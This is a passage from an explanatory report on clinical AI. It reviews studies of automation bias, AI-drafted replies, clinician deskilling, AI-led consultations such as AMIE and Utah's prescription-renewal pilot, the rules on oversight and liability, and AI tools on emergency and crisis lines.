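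Less experienced doctors may also benefit most from AI suggestions. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions helped them diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. Biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit.

These experiments show how doctors respond when an AI makes an error, but the harm to patients also depends on how often it makes one. The fictional mammogram product was wrong in 30% of cases, and a real product with that error rate would be a poor choice to buy.

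### Editing the AI's draft

An AI-written draft is also a first opinion. When software drafts a reply to a patient before the doctor has thought about the question, the draft determines what the reply initially covers, and the doctor has to notice what is wrong or missing.

In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) asked nine eye surgeons in India to answer 144 patient questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one surgeon wrote a reply from scratch, another could edit a draft by GPT-4o, and a third could tell the model what to change. Surgeons who could edit the draft did so for only 34 of the 144 questions (24%), and those who could instruct the model did so for 51 (35%).

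Surgeons caught some clear errors in the drafts. One draft assured patients that no needle goes into the eye during the operation, and a surgeon corrected it. Another told patients to fast for six hours, which a surgeon rejected because cataract patients usually have a local anaesthetic and need to fast for only two.

Surgeons also left in some advice they disagreed with. One draft allowed patients to wash their hair after a week. One surgeon would have told them to wait two weeks, but he left the sentence alone because it was "not completely wrong". Telling the model what to change also introduced a few errors, such as deleting the second sentence when the surgeon had asked it to remove the third.

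Despite this, other surgeons in the study, who did not know how each reply had been written, rated the draft-based replies as more accurate, more complete and less harmful. They rated 14 replies written from scratch as harmful, compared with seven directly edited ones and five revised by instruction. Length may explain part of the advantage, since replies written from scratch were about 90 characters long and edited drafts about 335. Sharma and colleagues planted no errors, so their study can't show what share of mistakes the surgeons would have caught.

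Surgeons took an average of 52 seconds to write from scratch and 28 seconds to work from an editable draft, but when they changed the draft, they took 50 seconds. The time saved came almost entirely from drafts they left alone, so a hospital that judged the tool by time saved would be rewarding doctors for not editing.

### Do clinicians lose skill?

Doctors who come to depend on an AI may do worse when it is off. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during a bowel examination, and they used it only on some days.

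The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the software arrived. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This was an observational study with no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so something else that changed that winter could explain the drop. Patients in the later period were also slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. However, the centres had no recorded reason for more than a third of the examinations, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

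The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, stayed at about 0.06 per examination. So doctors may have mainly missed less serious growths, although advanced ones were too rare to compare precisely.

Even if AI caused the drop, "deskilling" may be the wrong word, because the doctors may have searched less carefully on days without the software. They had 27.6 years of experience on average and would have had to lose skill within months. Scientific American quotes the researchers as suggesting that people can become "less motivated, less focused" without AI after continuous exposure to it. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, says more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

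Clinicians might also learn from the AI's advice, which could explain why those who saw Penda's red alerts came to trigger fewer of them. That evidence is stronger than the Polish study's because Penda had assigned clinicians at random, but it comes from visits with the software still running. To separate learning from dependence, researchers would have to turn the AI off and compare its former users with clinicians who had never had it. The kind of advice may matter too. A mark on a screen does part of the doctor's searching, whereas AI Consult commented on work the clinician had already done and gave reasons for its comments.

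### Do the remedies work?

Having doctors record their opinion before they see the AI's is the most direct protection against anchoring on the AI, but neither experiment that tested the order showed that this improves final accuracy. It does give the hospital a record of how often the AI corrects doctors and how often it misleads them.

Having the doctor give an opinion first also takes time. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors took an average of 631 seconds per case with the AI first and 688 with the AI second, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers excluded the six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions. An extra 92 seconds per patient would add about half an hour to a doctor's day over 20 patients.

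Giving reasons can make wrong advice more persuasive. In Xu and colleagues' study, a language model's explanation raised the accuracy of people without medical training by 13.4 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when the AI was wrong. With only an answer and a confidence score, their accuracy rose by 8.6 points and fell by 14.6. Explanations didn't make the doctors more accurate, but they brought the doctors' confidence closer to their accuracy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias. It would probably be safer for the AI to point the doctor to a blood result she can check than to give her a fluent argument.

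*Marking weak advice* has better support. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group saw a warning that gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test. Each recommendation they received also had an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour, based on the average judgement of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than those without the warnings (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the general warning from that of the individual ratings, and the colours may work less well on real errors, because the models rating the advice might make the same ones.

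Hiding weak advice would go further and remove some bad suggestions, but a doctor might take the silence to mean that the AI had found nothing wrong. Hiding the right advice would also require the software's confidence to be well calibrated.

The Polish doctors worked without AI in 648 of the 1,382 examinations analysed after the software was introduced, and detection without it still fell. If AI did cause the fall, regular practice without it was not enough to prevent the loss of skill. Practice with feedback on missed growths might work better, but Mori says there is no established solution.

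### When the AI should not wait

Requiring the doctor to give an opinion first would defeat the purpose of some software. Software that marks growths during a bowel examination has to do so while the growth is in view. Holding back a sepsis alert until the doctor records an opinion could delay treatment. If software detects a probable bleed on a brain scan that nobody has opened, it should alert the radiologist immediately.

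Designers could sometimes have the software signal urgency without revealing its diagnosis. It could move the brain scan to the top of the radiologist's list, then show its finding once she had looked. This would protect her independent reading with little delay, as long as the finding appeared automatically if she didn't respond quickly. Rosbach and colleagues found that experts relied on AI most when they were rushed, so protecting her independent reading is more important under time pressure.

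A strict order between clinician and AI is harder to keep during a conversation with a patient. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a voice-based assistant that made suggestions while doctors were still gathering information. If such an assistant waited for a final diagnosis, the patient might leave before it could point out a question the doctor hadn't asked. It could prompt the doctor to ask the breathless man with the swollen leg about recent travel without naming a diagnosis.

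## Can an AI lead the consultation while a clinician supervises?

In the consultations described so far, a clinician questioned the patient and the AI advised. In some newer systems, the AI questions the patient and a clinician supervises. Google's AMIE has done this well with actors and, in one small study, with real patients, but a physician watched every conversation with a real patient from start to finish. There is much less evidence that lighter supervision is safe.

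### What leading requires

An AI that leads a consultation has to choose the next question, revise its diagnosis as the patient answers and recognise when it has enough information to stop. If it can't reach a safe decision, it has to hand the patient over to a clinician.

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI-led consultation can go wrong. A 41-year-old woman types that she has had a headache since yesterday. She doesn't mention that the pain peaked within seconds, which can be a sign of bleeding around the brain, and the AI doesn't ask. It suggests a tension headache or migraine and recommends routine follow-up.

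Horvitz and Barry's test for information applies to questions too: one is worth asking only if its answer could change the decision. Suppose a headache like hers has a 1% chance of being a bleed, and the AI should send anyone above 2% for a scan. Suppose also that 80% of people with a bleed, and 10% of people without one, would say that the pain peaked within seconds. If she says yes, the chance of a bleed becomes:

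(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 7.5%

If she says no, it falls to about 0.2%, so her answer determines whether she has the scan. Choosing the best single question each time can still fail, because sometimes two answers matter only in combination.

Language models seem to be better at listing questions than at choosing among them. *Asking the Right Questions* (McCoy, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared forms written by six models with forms written by Stanford specialists. Doctors fill in these forms when they consult a specialist in writing. OpenAI's o3 included 92.2% of the specialists' items, but its forms were more than two and a half times as long. When the researchers cut its forms to the length of the specialists' by keeping only the highest-ranked items, coverage fell to 60.4%, and in psychiatry to 36%. These forms were for doctors, but patients answering an AI's questions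 will also tire of a long list.

Models may also fail to identify when they have too little information. In 1,000 simulated headache consultations that Sivanathan and colleagues cite, models identified that they couldn't yet decide in 5.2% of cases with a complete history and 13.8% with only a fifth of the history.

Handing uncertain cases to a clinician can help. In a telemedicine study from the same review, an AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of visits where its confidence passed a set level, and in 87.0% of the rest. However, the study excluded patients with several unrelated problems or no reasonably clear diagnosis, who may need a handover most.

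Sivanathan and colleagues argue from such evidence that language models aren't yet safe for triage with little or no clinician involvement. Their best support is a randomised study of 1,298 members of the public using GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The models identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios when given complete written cases. When people described the problem themselves, the figure fell below 34.5%, and these people did no better than those without an AI. The three models are old, so the size of the gap may have changed.

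The review ran no tests of its own. Eight of its 13 authors list the company Atman Labs as an affiliation, but the review declares no conflict of interest.

### Training a model to choose tests

Developers can train a model to gather evidence instead of relying on its default behavior. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents for Hypothesis-Driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, did this with LA-CDM, a system for patients who arrive at hospital with abdominal pain. Starting from the patient's history, one part of the system names the most likely diagnosis with a confidence score. Another part then requests a test or gives a final diagnosis. The cycle repeats after each test result.

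Both parts use the same small language model, which the researchers trained in three ways. They showed it the correct diagnosis for many incomplete sets of evidence. They rewarded it for accurate confidence scores. They also let it work through cases by trial and error, rewarding correct diagnoses and penalizing each test in proportion to its price.

The confidence reward is log(c) if the diagnosis is right and log(1 − c) if it is wrong, where c is the stated confidence. If the true chance of being right is p, the average reward is:

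p × log(c) + (1 − p) × log(1 − c)

The average reward is highest when c equals p. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time averages −0.67 if it reports 60% confidence and −0.98 if it reports 90%, so overstating its confidence lowers its reward.

The researchers used the records of 2,400 real patients, each with appendicitis, pancreatitis, diverticulitis, or gallbladder inflammation, and set some of the records aside for testing.

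| Version | Average accuracy across the four diseases | Average cost of tests |
|---|---|---|
| LA-CDM before training | 64.5% | $1,522 |
| Trained without a penalty for cost | 82.3% | $1,428 |
| Trained with the penalty | 81.3% | $1,296 |
| A similar model given all the results at once | 92.8% | $3,793 |

Training helped, but less than it appears from the first row, because a simpler untrained method reached 74.9%. The trained system also chose sensible tests, most often an ultrasound for a suspected gallbladder problem and a CT scan for appendicitis.

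As the last row shows, getting every test result led to more correct diagnoses than stopping early, but each additional one cost more than $20,000 in extra tests. A health service might refuse to pay that for a mild illness but accept it for appendicitis, which can kill. The training penalized every wrong diagnosis equally, so it did not teach the system to take more care to avoid the dangerous ones.

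LA-CDM also had an easier task than a doctor in an emergency department. It was given the four possible diseases and a history that a clinician had already taken. When it requested a test that the patient's doctors hadn't ordered, it received a message that the result was unavailable, so it couldn't learn whether that test would have helped.

### Revising a judgement

The previous section described an AI that anchored on doctors' answers, but models can also anchor on their own. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) tested this with the records of 2,000 intensive care patients, half of whom later needed a breathing tube and ventilator. At several points in the first day, a model estimated the patient's risk of needing ventilation within 24 hours. It saw only the patient's data in one condition and also saw its own previous assessment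 in the other.

Showing the earlier assessment to Qwen3-8B, the main model, made its new estimate less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%. Average error also rose in the other seven models, which were Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, Gemma-3-12B and two versions of MedGemma, a medical model. The increases were small, from 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points.

A more direct experiment changed only the earlier risk estimate, not the patient's data. Raising the earlier estimate from 10% to 90% increased Qwen3-8B's new estimate by 26 points on average. Strong signs of worsening raised the model's estimate by 45 points, while equally strong signs of improvement lowered it by only 26. This gap arose partly because many estimates were already low and had little room to fall, but some of the gap remained after the researchers corrected for that.

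Warning the model that its earlier assessment might be wrong made its errors slightly larger. Another remedy let the earlier assessment influence the new one only when measurements such as blood oxygen had moved in the same direction. This removed much of the harm but discarded the earlier assessment in about 94% of cases. For these models, a fresh estimate from the current data was usually better.

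All eight models are fairly small, and Qwen3-8B was barely better than chance at predicting who would need ventilation. A stronger model might rely less on its earlier answer. US federal agencies funded the research, and none of the models' developers are listed as funders.

### AMIE with actors

AMIE, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, is Google's system for text conversations with patients. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), patient actors worked through 149 scenarios, consulting both AMIE and a primary care physician in random order. Specialist physicians and the actors rated the consultations. AMIE matched or beat the primary care physicians on most measures, but the physicians had to work by text chat, which few of them do in practice.

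A later version of AMIE left the diagnosis to a physician. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) told AMIE to take a history without giving individual medical advice, such as a diagnosis or treatment plan. A second AI program checked each message for such advice before the patient saw it. AMIE then wrote a clinical note and drafted a message to the patient. A physician could read the conversation, edit both documents and either approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

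The researchers compared AMIE with two groups of clinicians who followed the same restrictions: 20 early-career primary care physicians, and 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Across 60 scenarios with actors, AMIE's first diagnosis was correct in 81.7% after a physician's review, compared with 53.3% for the early-career physicians and 63.3% for the other group. AMIE also covered 64% of the warning signs on a checklist, while the early-career physicians covered 40% and the other group covered 52%.

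This comparison favours AMIE because the clinicians had no training in the unusual arrangement, and physicians in particular are used to discussing possible diagnoses during a consultation. Raters judged that 90% of AMIE's conversations contained no individual advice, compared with 72% of the early-career physicians'.

The supervising physicians approved AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93% of scenarios. Their reviews took about 40% less time than physicians in the earlier AMIE study had spent on complete consultations by text. At that rate, a physician could supervise five patients in the time it takes to consult with three. That is a useful saving, but it wouldn't let one doctor oversee dozens of simultaneous conversations.

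The review did not reliably improve the result either. Independent raters found that the physicians' edits made AMIE's diagnoses better in only about 7% of scenarios and worse in about 22%. They also thought the physician had failed to edit the message to the patient appropriately in 43%. Although the edits did correct some invented details and add safety advice, which the ratings may not have captured, a high approval rate is poor evidence that supervision works.

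### AMIE with real patients

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) report that AMIE questioned 100 patients of a Boston primary care practice from April to November 2025. Patients answered by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Unlike the restricted version, this version told patients about possible diagnoses to discuss with their clinician. The clinician was meant to receive the transcript and a summary before the appointment.

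A physician watched each conversation live through a shared screen. She had to stop it if she saw a risk of harm or serious distress, or if the patient asked. Afterwards she talked to the patient and corrected any errors. The physicians didn't have to stop any conversations, but they spoke up in three. In one, the physician asked further questions to rule out an emergency. In another, she clarified when the patient should seek emergency care.

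Zero stops in 100 conversations is compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3%. The study also excluded the patients most likely to need a stop. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and the researchers excluded patients who were pregnant or seeking mental health care.

AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 88 of the 98 patients who kept their appointments, and its first choice matched it in 55. In about half of the cases, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis, so AMIE may sometimes have agreed with a clinician's mistake. Physicians who rated AMIE's and the clinicians' work without knowing which was which found no significant difference in the diagnoses or in the safety of the treatment plans, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had an advantage because they could examine the patient and read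 both the medical record and AMIE's conversation.

AMIE's confidence rose during each conversation, but its diagnoses were no more likely to be right when its confidence was higher. If it used rising confidence to decide when to stop asking questions, it could stop as readily with a wrong diagnosis as with a right one.

Supervision saved no physician time in this study because it lasted through the conversation and the discussion afterwards. The study also had no comparison group without AMIE, so it can't show whether patients did better with it. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded this study and the one with restricted advice.

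### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot that gives an AI more freedom to act by letting software from Doctronic, a health technology company, renew existing prescriptions. The patient answers questions about symptoms, side effects and other medicines, and if the software finds no problem, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy.

At launch the scheme covered about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions. It excluded painkillers with a risk of addiction, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. The software can't start a patient on a new drug under the scheme. It must pass a renewal request to a physician if it is uncertain or if an answer suggests a problem. Physicians had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software could renew that class by itself.

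A review of 250 prescription renewals is good at finding common mistakes but can easily miss rare ones. If one renewal in 100 were dangerous, physicians would have about a 92% chance of seeing at least one, assuming they recognised it. If one in 1,000 were dangerous, they would have a 78% chance of seeing none, even though 100,000 renewals at that rate would include about 100 dangerous ones.

Later checks can help the company correct its software, but they may come too late for the patient. If a physician discovers a week later that the software renewed a prescription despite the patient's failing kidneys, the physician can phone the patient, but the patient may already have taken seven tablets.

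Doctronic's main evidence at launch was that its AI's treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. This is little evidence of how well the AI handles prescription renewals. Most renewals are so routine that even software that approved every one would usually agree with the physician, so the important measure is how often the AI renews a drug that a careful physician would have stopped.

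### What makes supervision real?

A supervisor has to be able to change the outcome. This requires the right information, enough time and the power to act.

In the headache case, a physician might receive a tidy summary that describes a mild headache and recommends rest. Nothing in it is false, but it doesn't mention how quickly the pain began. She would have to notice the omission, then check whether the AI had asked. Listing the important questions the AI had not asked in the summary would make this easier.

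Time was a problem even in the closely supervised Boston study. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, clinicians reported that they hadn't had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the appointment. This was partly because staff had to send the documents by e-mail. A hospital that counted those clinicians as supervisors would have been wrong in roughly a quarter of the surveyed visits.

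The physicians in the study by Vedadi and colleagues had the information, but they complained in interviews that they couldn't contact the patient directly or escalate care flexibly. Supervisors have more control over Mo, a chatbot from the French health company Alan. According to Vedadi and colleagues, a general practitioner can edit Mo's replies or take over, and must rate each reply within 15 minutes. That delay is probably acceptable for a rash but too long for chest pain.

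A hospital could test its supervisors by adding known errors to simulated cases and counting how many they catch at their normal workload. The errors should include omissions, since a question the AI didn't ask is harder to spot than a wrong dose. This count would be more informative than the share of AI decisions the supervisors approve.

### The legal line between advising and acting

American law exempts some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must advise a health professional, not a patient, and must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

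The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. Software can meet the review condition by explaining in plain language what data it used, how it reached its recommendation and how well it performed in testing. It should also point out missing patient information. The FDA now generally lets software offer a single recommendation without regulating it as a device if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

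The exemption still excludes time-critical advice, because a clinician in an emergency is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning. A program that suggests a blood-pressure drug at a routine visit could therefore qualify, but one that warns of a cardiac arrest in the next few minutes could not. A product that told patients their possible diagnoses, as AMIE did in Boston, wouldn't qualify either, even with close physician supervision.

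Utah's pilot raises the unsettled question of whether software that renews a prescription is practising medicine, which states regulate, or is a device under the FDA's authority. A state can relax its own rules on who may prescribe, but it can't waive federal device law.

The EU's AI Act sets a more explicit duty of human oversight for *high-risk* systems, which include most diagnostic software and systems for emergency triage. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, stop them, and stay aware of automation bias. Hospitals and other users must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act sets no minimum time for a doctor's review and no limit on how many patients she may supervise, so a hospital could appoint a qualified supervisor and still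 give her too much to check.

The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for emergency triage, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices. European law on medical devices applies in the meantime.

### Who is liable?

If an AI takes the history and a physician approves its plan, an injured patient will probably sue the physician first. In the United States, courts usually judge malpractice by whether the physician gave the care that a reasonably competent physician would have given. Following a computer's advice is not a defence in itself. The hospital may be liable for its employees' mistakes, and also for choosing unsuitable software or giving supervisors too little time.

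The developer may be liable if a defect in the software caused the injury, but American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product under product liability law. The developer can also argue that the physician was responsible for checking the advice, which could leave her liable for an error she had little chance of catching.

A new EU directive removes some of this doubt by treating software, including AI, as a product. It covers products sold from 9 December 2026. Patients will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. A court may presume a defect if the technology is too complex for the patient to prove one. In 2025, the European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability.

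Courts have yet to settle how these rules apply when an AI leads. They may have to decide how thoroughly a physician must check the patient history an AI has taken, and whether she is negligent if she rejects advice that turns out to be right. Under the Utah scheme, they may also face cases in which no physician saw the decision. Doctronic took out malpractice insurance that covers its AI, so there may be money to compensate a patient, but it is unclear whether a court would judge the software as it would a doctor or a faulty product.

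## How does AI assist the people who answer emergency and crisis lines?

On most emergency and crisis lines, a trained person still leads the conversation. AI may warn that person without being asked, draft a reply on request, or help decide whom to answer first. In a Danish trial, software recognised more cardiac arrests than emergency call-takers did, but its alerts did not significantly improve the call-takers' recognition. Counsellors on an Indian helpline liked having an AI draft replies, but the study did not measure whether clients benefited.

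### An alert for cardiac arrest

A person whose heart has stopped needs chest compressions immediately, and often only the caller can give them. The call-taker, or dispatcher, has to recognise the cardiac arrest from the caller's description before explaining what to do.

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested software to help dispatchers recognize cardiac arrest at Copenhagen's emergency medical service, where the dispatchers are nurses and paramedics. The software converted the call into text and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. If the probability passed a threshold, a conspicuous passive alert could appear on the dispatcher's screen. The dispatcher could ignore it, but if she accepted it, the protocol required her to send an ambulance and a physician at once.

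Between September 2018 and December 2019 the software processed 169,049 calls, including 1,110 about cardiac arrests. It detected 85.0% of the arrests, while the dispatchers recognised 77.5%. However, only 17.8% of the software's alerts were correct, whereas the dispatchers were right in 55.8% of the calls they treated as cardiac arrests.

To test whether the alerts helped, the researchers randomly chose which ones dispatchers would see. They then compared 654 calls in which the software had correctly detected a cardiac arrest.

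| | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert hidden (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher started explaining chest compressions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. A rough calculation from the counts puts the 95% confidence interval for the difference in recognition between about two percentage points worse and seven points better with alerts, so the trial doesn't rule out a useful benefit.

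### Why did the alerts make so little difference?

The alerts had little room to improve recognition. The trial analysed only arrests that the software had detected, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of those without seeing an alert. Accepting every alert would therefore have raised recognition by only 9.5 points, less than the ten-point improvement that Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect. The dispatchers' lower overall figure of 77.5% includes arrests that the software missed, where no alert could have helped.

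The alerts didn't make dispatchers noticeably faster either. Dispatchers recognised the arrest about 20 seconds after an alert appeared, compared with 22 seconds after it would have appeared when it was hidden. Most seem to have reached their own conclusion at their usual pace.

Dispatchers also missed some cardiac arrests even when a correct alert was on the screen. They missed 22 of the 318 arrests, and would have missed about 30 at the hidden-alert group's rate. If that difference was real, the alerts helped them recognize only about a quarter of the arrests they would otherwise have missed.

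The dispatchers had some reason to be sceptical, since more than four in five alerts were false, and they may have developed alert fatigue. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the software didn't explain its predictions. A dispatcher couldn't tell whether an alert came from a remark about strange breathing or a transcription error.

Blomberg and colleagues think they should have given the dispatchers more training. The same dispatchers handled calls with and without alerts, so they may have learned from the alerts and done better on calls without them. This would have narrowed the gap between the two groups of calls.

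If dispatchers had accepted every alert, they would have recognised another 54 arrests across both groups, but they would also have sent a full cardiac-arrest response to 1,519 more calls that didn't need one. That is about 28 unnecessary responses for each extra arrest recognised, and 2.7% more ambulances dispatched. By Horvitz's rule, accepting every alert would be worthwhile if recognising an arrest did more than 28 times as much good as an unnecessary response did harm. That is plausible in a city with ambulances to spare, but less so in a district with only one crew.

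When a warning has an 18% chance of being right, the software could prompt the dispatcher to ask whether the patient is breathing normally, which may be better than sending a physician. The question takes a few seconds and could expose many false alarms. The trial didn't test such a prompt, and its outcomes did not include survival. Its software predates today's language models, so a newer system might raise fewer false alarms, though dispatchers would still have to act on the correct warnings.

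### Drafts on request in India

A drafting tool can let counsellors decide when to ask for help. Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling*, studied a copilot of this kind on a free WhatsApp crisis line in India. From March 2025, counsellors could request a draft reply at any point in a conversation. The draft appeared in a separate panel, where they could send, edit or discard it. The helpline made the copilot available to more than 200 counsellors.

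The researchers interviewed 20 counsellors, observed eight sessions of live work and surveyed 56 counsellors. Of those surveyed, 98.2% called the copilot helpful or extremely helpful, about 80% said it made them more efficient, and 79% said it reduced their stress. Fewer (54%) thought switching to it fitted their approach to counselling.

In interviews, counsellors described using the AI when they were stuck or overloaded. One said it reminded them to be empathetic when they were rushing. Others said it had picked up details they had missed, such as the absence of a client's husband.

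The survey probably overstates enthusiasm among counsellors as a whole. The researchers sent it only to people who had used the copilot for at least a month, and the helpline's leadership helped recruit them. The interviews also included people who had stopped using the copilot or never started.

To analyse edits, Pham and colleagues began with 94,209 messages from 108 counsellors. They excluded drafts that counsellors had either rejected or sent almost unchanged, leaving 27,778. The excluded 70.5% appears to combine both groups, so it is not an acceptance rate.

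A language model then classified the edits, and the researchers checked a random sample of its work. Counsellors removed a question in 55.0% of the edited messages and a statement of empathy in 33.5%. They reworded a question in 25.7%, made the message more specific in 16.5% and added empathy in 7.5%. Some messages had more than one kind of edit.

### Letting the client lead

A question puts pressure on the client to answer, which gives the asker some control over what comes next. One draft in the study ended by asking what the client would like to focus on or talk about next. The counsellor replaced the question with an assurance that they were there to listen. The client could then go on with the story, change the subject or take time before replying.

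The copilot's drafts often took the initiative away from the client, though never from the counsellor. Some of the counsellors the researchers observed removed or softened early questions to build trust and let the client guide the conversation. Others complained that the copilot moved to coping techniques "way too soon" or steered towards solutions before the client had opened up.

Removing a question isn't always right, because a counsellor who needs to know whether a suicidal client has a plan has to ask. Some counsellors valued the copilot's questions. Pham and colleagues don't report whether the deleted questions came early or late in conversations, or whether the conversations were high-risk. The deletions affected only about 16% of the 94,209 messages. For most of the others, counsellors either left the draft almost unchanged or rejected it completely.

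It is harder to tell why counsellors deleted the copilot's empathetic phrases. In their answers to the survey's open questions, they mentioned empathetic phrasing more often than any other benefit. But their most common complaint was that the copilot repeated itself, so they may have liked the empathetic phrases and deleted them only when they were repeated.

### High-risk conversations

Overall, 67.9% of the surveyed counsellors agreed that the copilot helped them keep clients physically safe. The newest counsellors were much less convinced.

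| Counselling experience | Counsellors surveyed | Agreed that it helped with safety |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 6 months | 20 | 45.0% |
| 6–12 months | 13 | 84.6% |
| 1–3 years | 16 | 75.0% |
| More than 3 years | 7 | 85.7% |

The groups are small, and the last figure is six people out of seven. Workload may also explain part of the difference. One counsellor with more than three years' experience, who often handled up to three clients at once, said the copilot could suggest extra safety checks. A newer counsellor, who took one client at a time, preferred to focus on the person in danger and said "I can write a better response than waiting for the copilot".

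Counsellors also disagreed in their open answers. Eleven said the copilot helped most in cases involving suicide or self-harm, while eight said it helped least in those cases. Some complained that editing drafts caused delays and that the tool was of limited use for detecting suicidal thoughts.

Like the first version of Penda's AI Consult, the copilot can't help a counsellor who overlooks a sign of danger and so doesn't ask it. *Helping the Helper* (2023) describes a compromise for volunteers who counsel their peers online. When the tool's confidence is high, it offers strategies and example replies without being asked, and the volunteer can open them, edit one or ignore them all.

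### Authenticity and skill

Of the counsellors interviewed, 90% worried about authenticity, though this figure may be too high because a theme counted if any one of three coders found it. One counsellor said of the drafts, "They're still not my sentences." Only 10.7% of survey respondents raised the issue, but they did so without being prompted, so the true share may be higher.

Clients sometimes asked counsellors whether they were an AI, and 70% of interviewees said they used the copilot less after such questions. But clients on this helpline were already suspicious before it had a copilot. In *Are you an AI?*, Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 75,777 of its conversations from May 2024 to March 2025. They report that counsellors conducted all of them without AI, although the helpline introduced the copilot on 8 March, during the final weeks of that period.

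Clients suspected an AI in 1.5% of these conversations, and the share rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025. Of the 1,157 clients who suspected an AI, about a fifth said they wanted a human and two clients said they wanted an AI. Their suspicions often followed an unanswered question or a repetitive or impersonal reply. A tired person handling several chats can also miss questions or send such replies. Some clients may have been reacting to the automated messages that open many conversations. In *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services*, young adults with suicidal thoughts also disliked crisis text line replies that felt generic or robotic.

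When counsellors on the Indian helpline reassured suspicious clients, 55% of the clients became less suspicious and another 28% moved on. When counsellors changed the subject, about half of the clients kept pressing, became frustrated or left. A counsellor who uses a copilot can truthfully reassure clients that a person is reading their messages and deciding what to send, but not that a person wrote every sentence. The helpline should therefore decide what to say about the copilot before clients ask.

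Counsellors were also divided about how the copilot affected their skills. In the survey, 69.6% said it had improved their skills, but more than half of the interviewees worried about losing skills, as some researchers fear doctors might. One counsellor expected to move to phone calls later and feared being unprepared for them. Another avoided the copilot because they wanted to learn the work first.

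Automated feedback could help counsellors practise writing their own replies. *Automated Behavioral Coding to Enhance the Effectiveness of Motivational Interviewing* proposes software that comments on a counsellor's message before she sends it, for example so that she can turn a yes-or-no question into an open one. She would still have to think of a reply, so she would save less time than with a complete draft.

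Pham and colleagues did not test counsellors' skills or measure client outcomes. They say earlier work at the same helpline found that the copilot improved counselling quality on 23 measures, but they give no reference, sample size or results, so the claim adds little evidence beyond the counsellors' favourable opinions.

### Who gets an answer first?

When more people contact a crisis line than its counsellors can answer, software can move the most urgent messages to the front of the queue before a counsellor has talked to anyone in it. Crawford, Earle and colleagues (2026) report in *Exploring Applications of AI in the Crisis Line Sector* that it is unknown how many crisis lines use AI for this or any other purpose. They were screening 3,380 records for a review due by winter 2027.

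Crisis Text Line, an American charity whose volunteers give support by text message, has published accounts of its own system. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *using data to help people in distress get help faster* reports that counsellors at first read all the waiting messages and judged who needed help most. Automatic ranking also shortened waits for texters in less urgent need, perhaps because counsellors no longer spent time reading the queue.

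Crisis Text Line's first automatic method for ranking conversations was a list of about 50 words, such as "die" and "suicide". Any of these words sent a conversation to the top of the queue, according to the charity's *Embracing AI to Save Lives*. The list gave priority to people who wrote that they were *not* suicidal, but missed someone who wrote about walking towards a bridge.

The charity then trained a model on opening messages from conversations that counsellors had later classified as high-risk. The model used *pointwise mutual information*, which measures how strongly a word or phrase is associated with an outcome:

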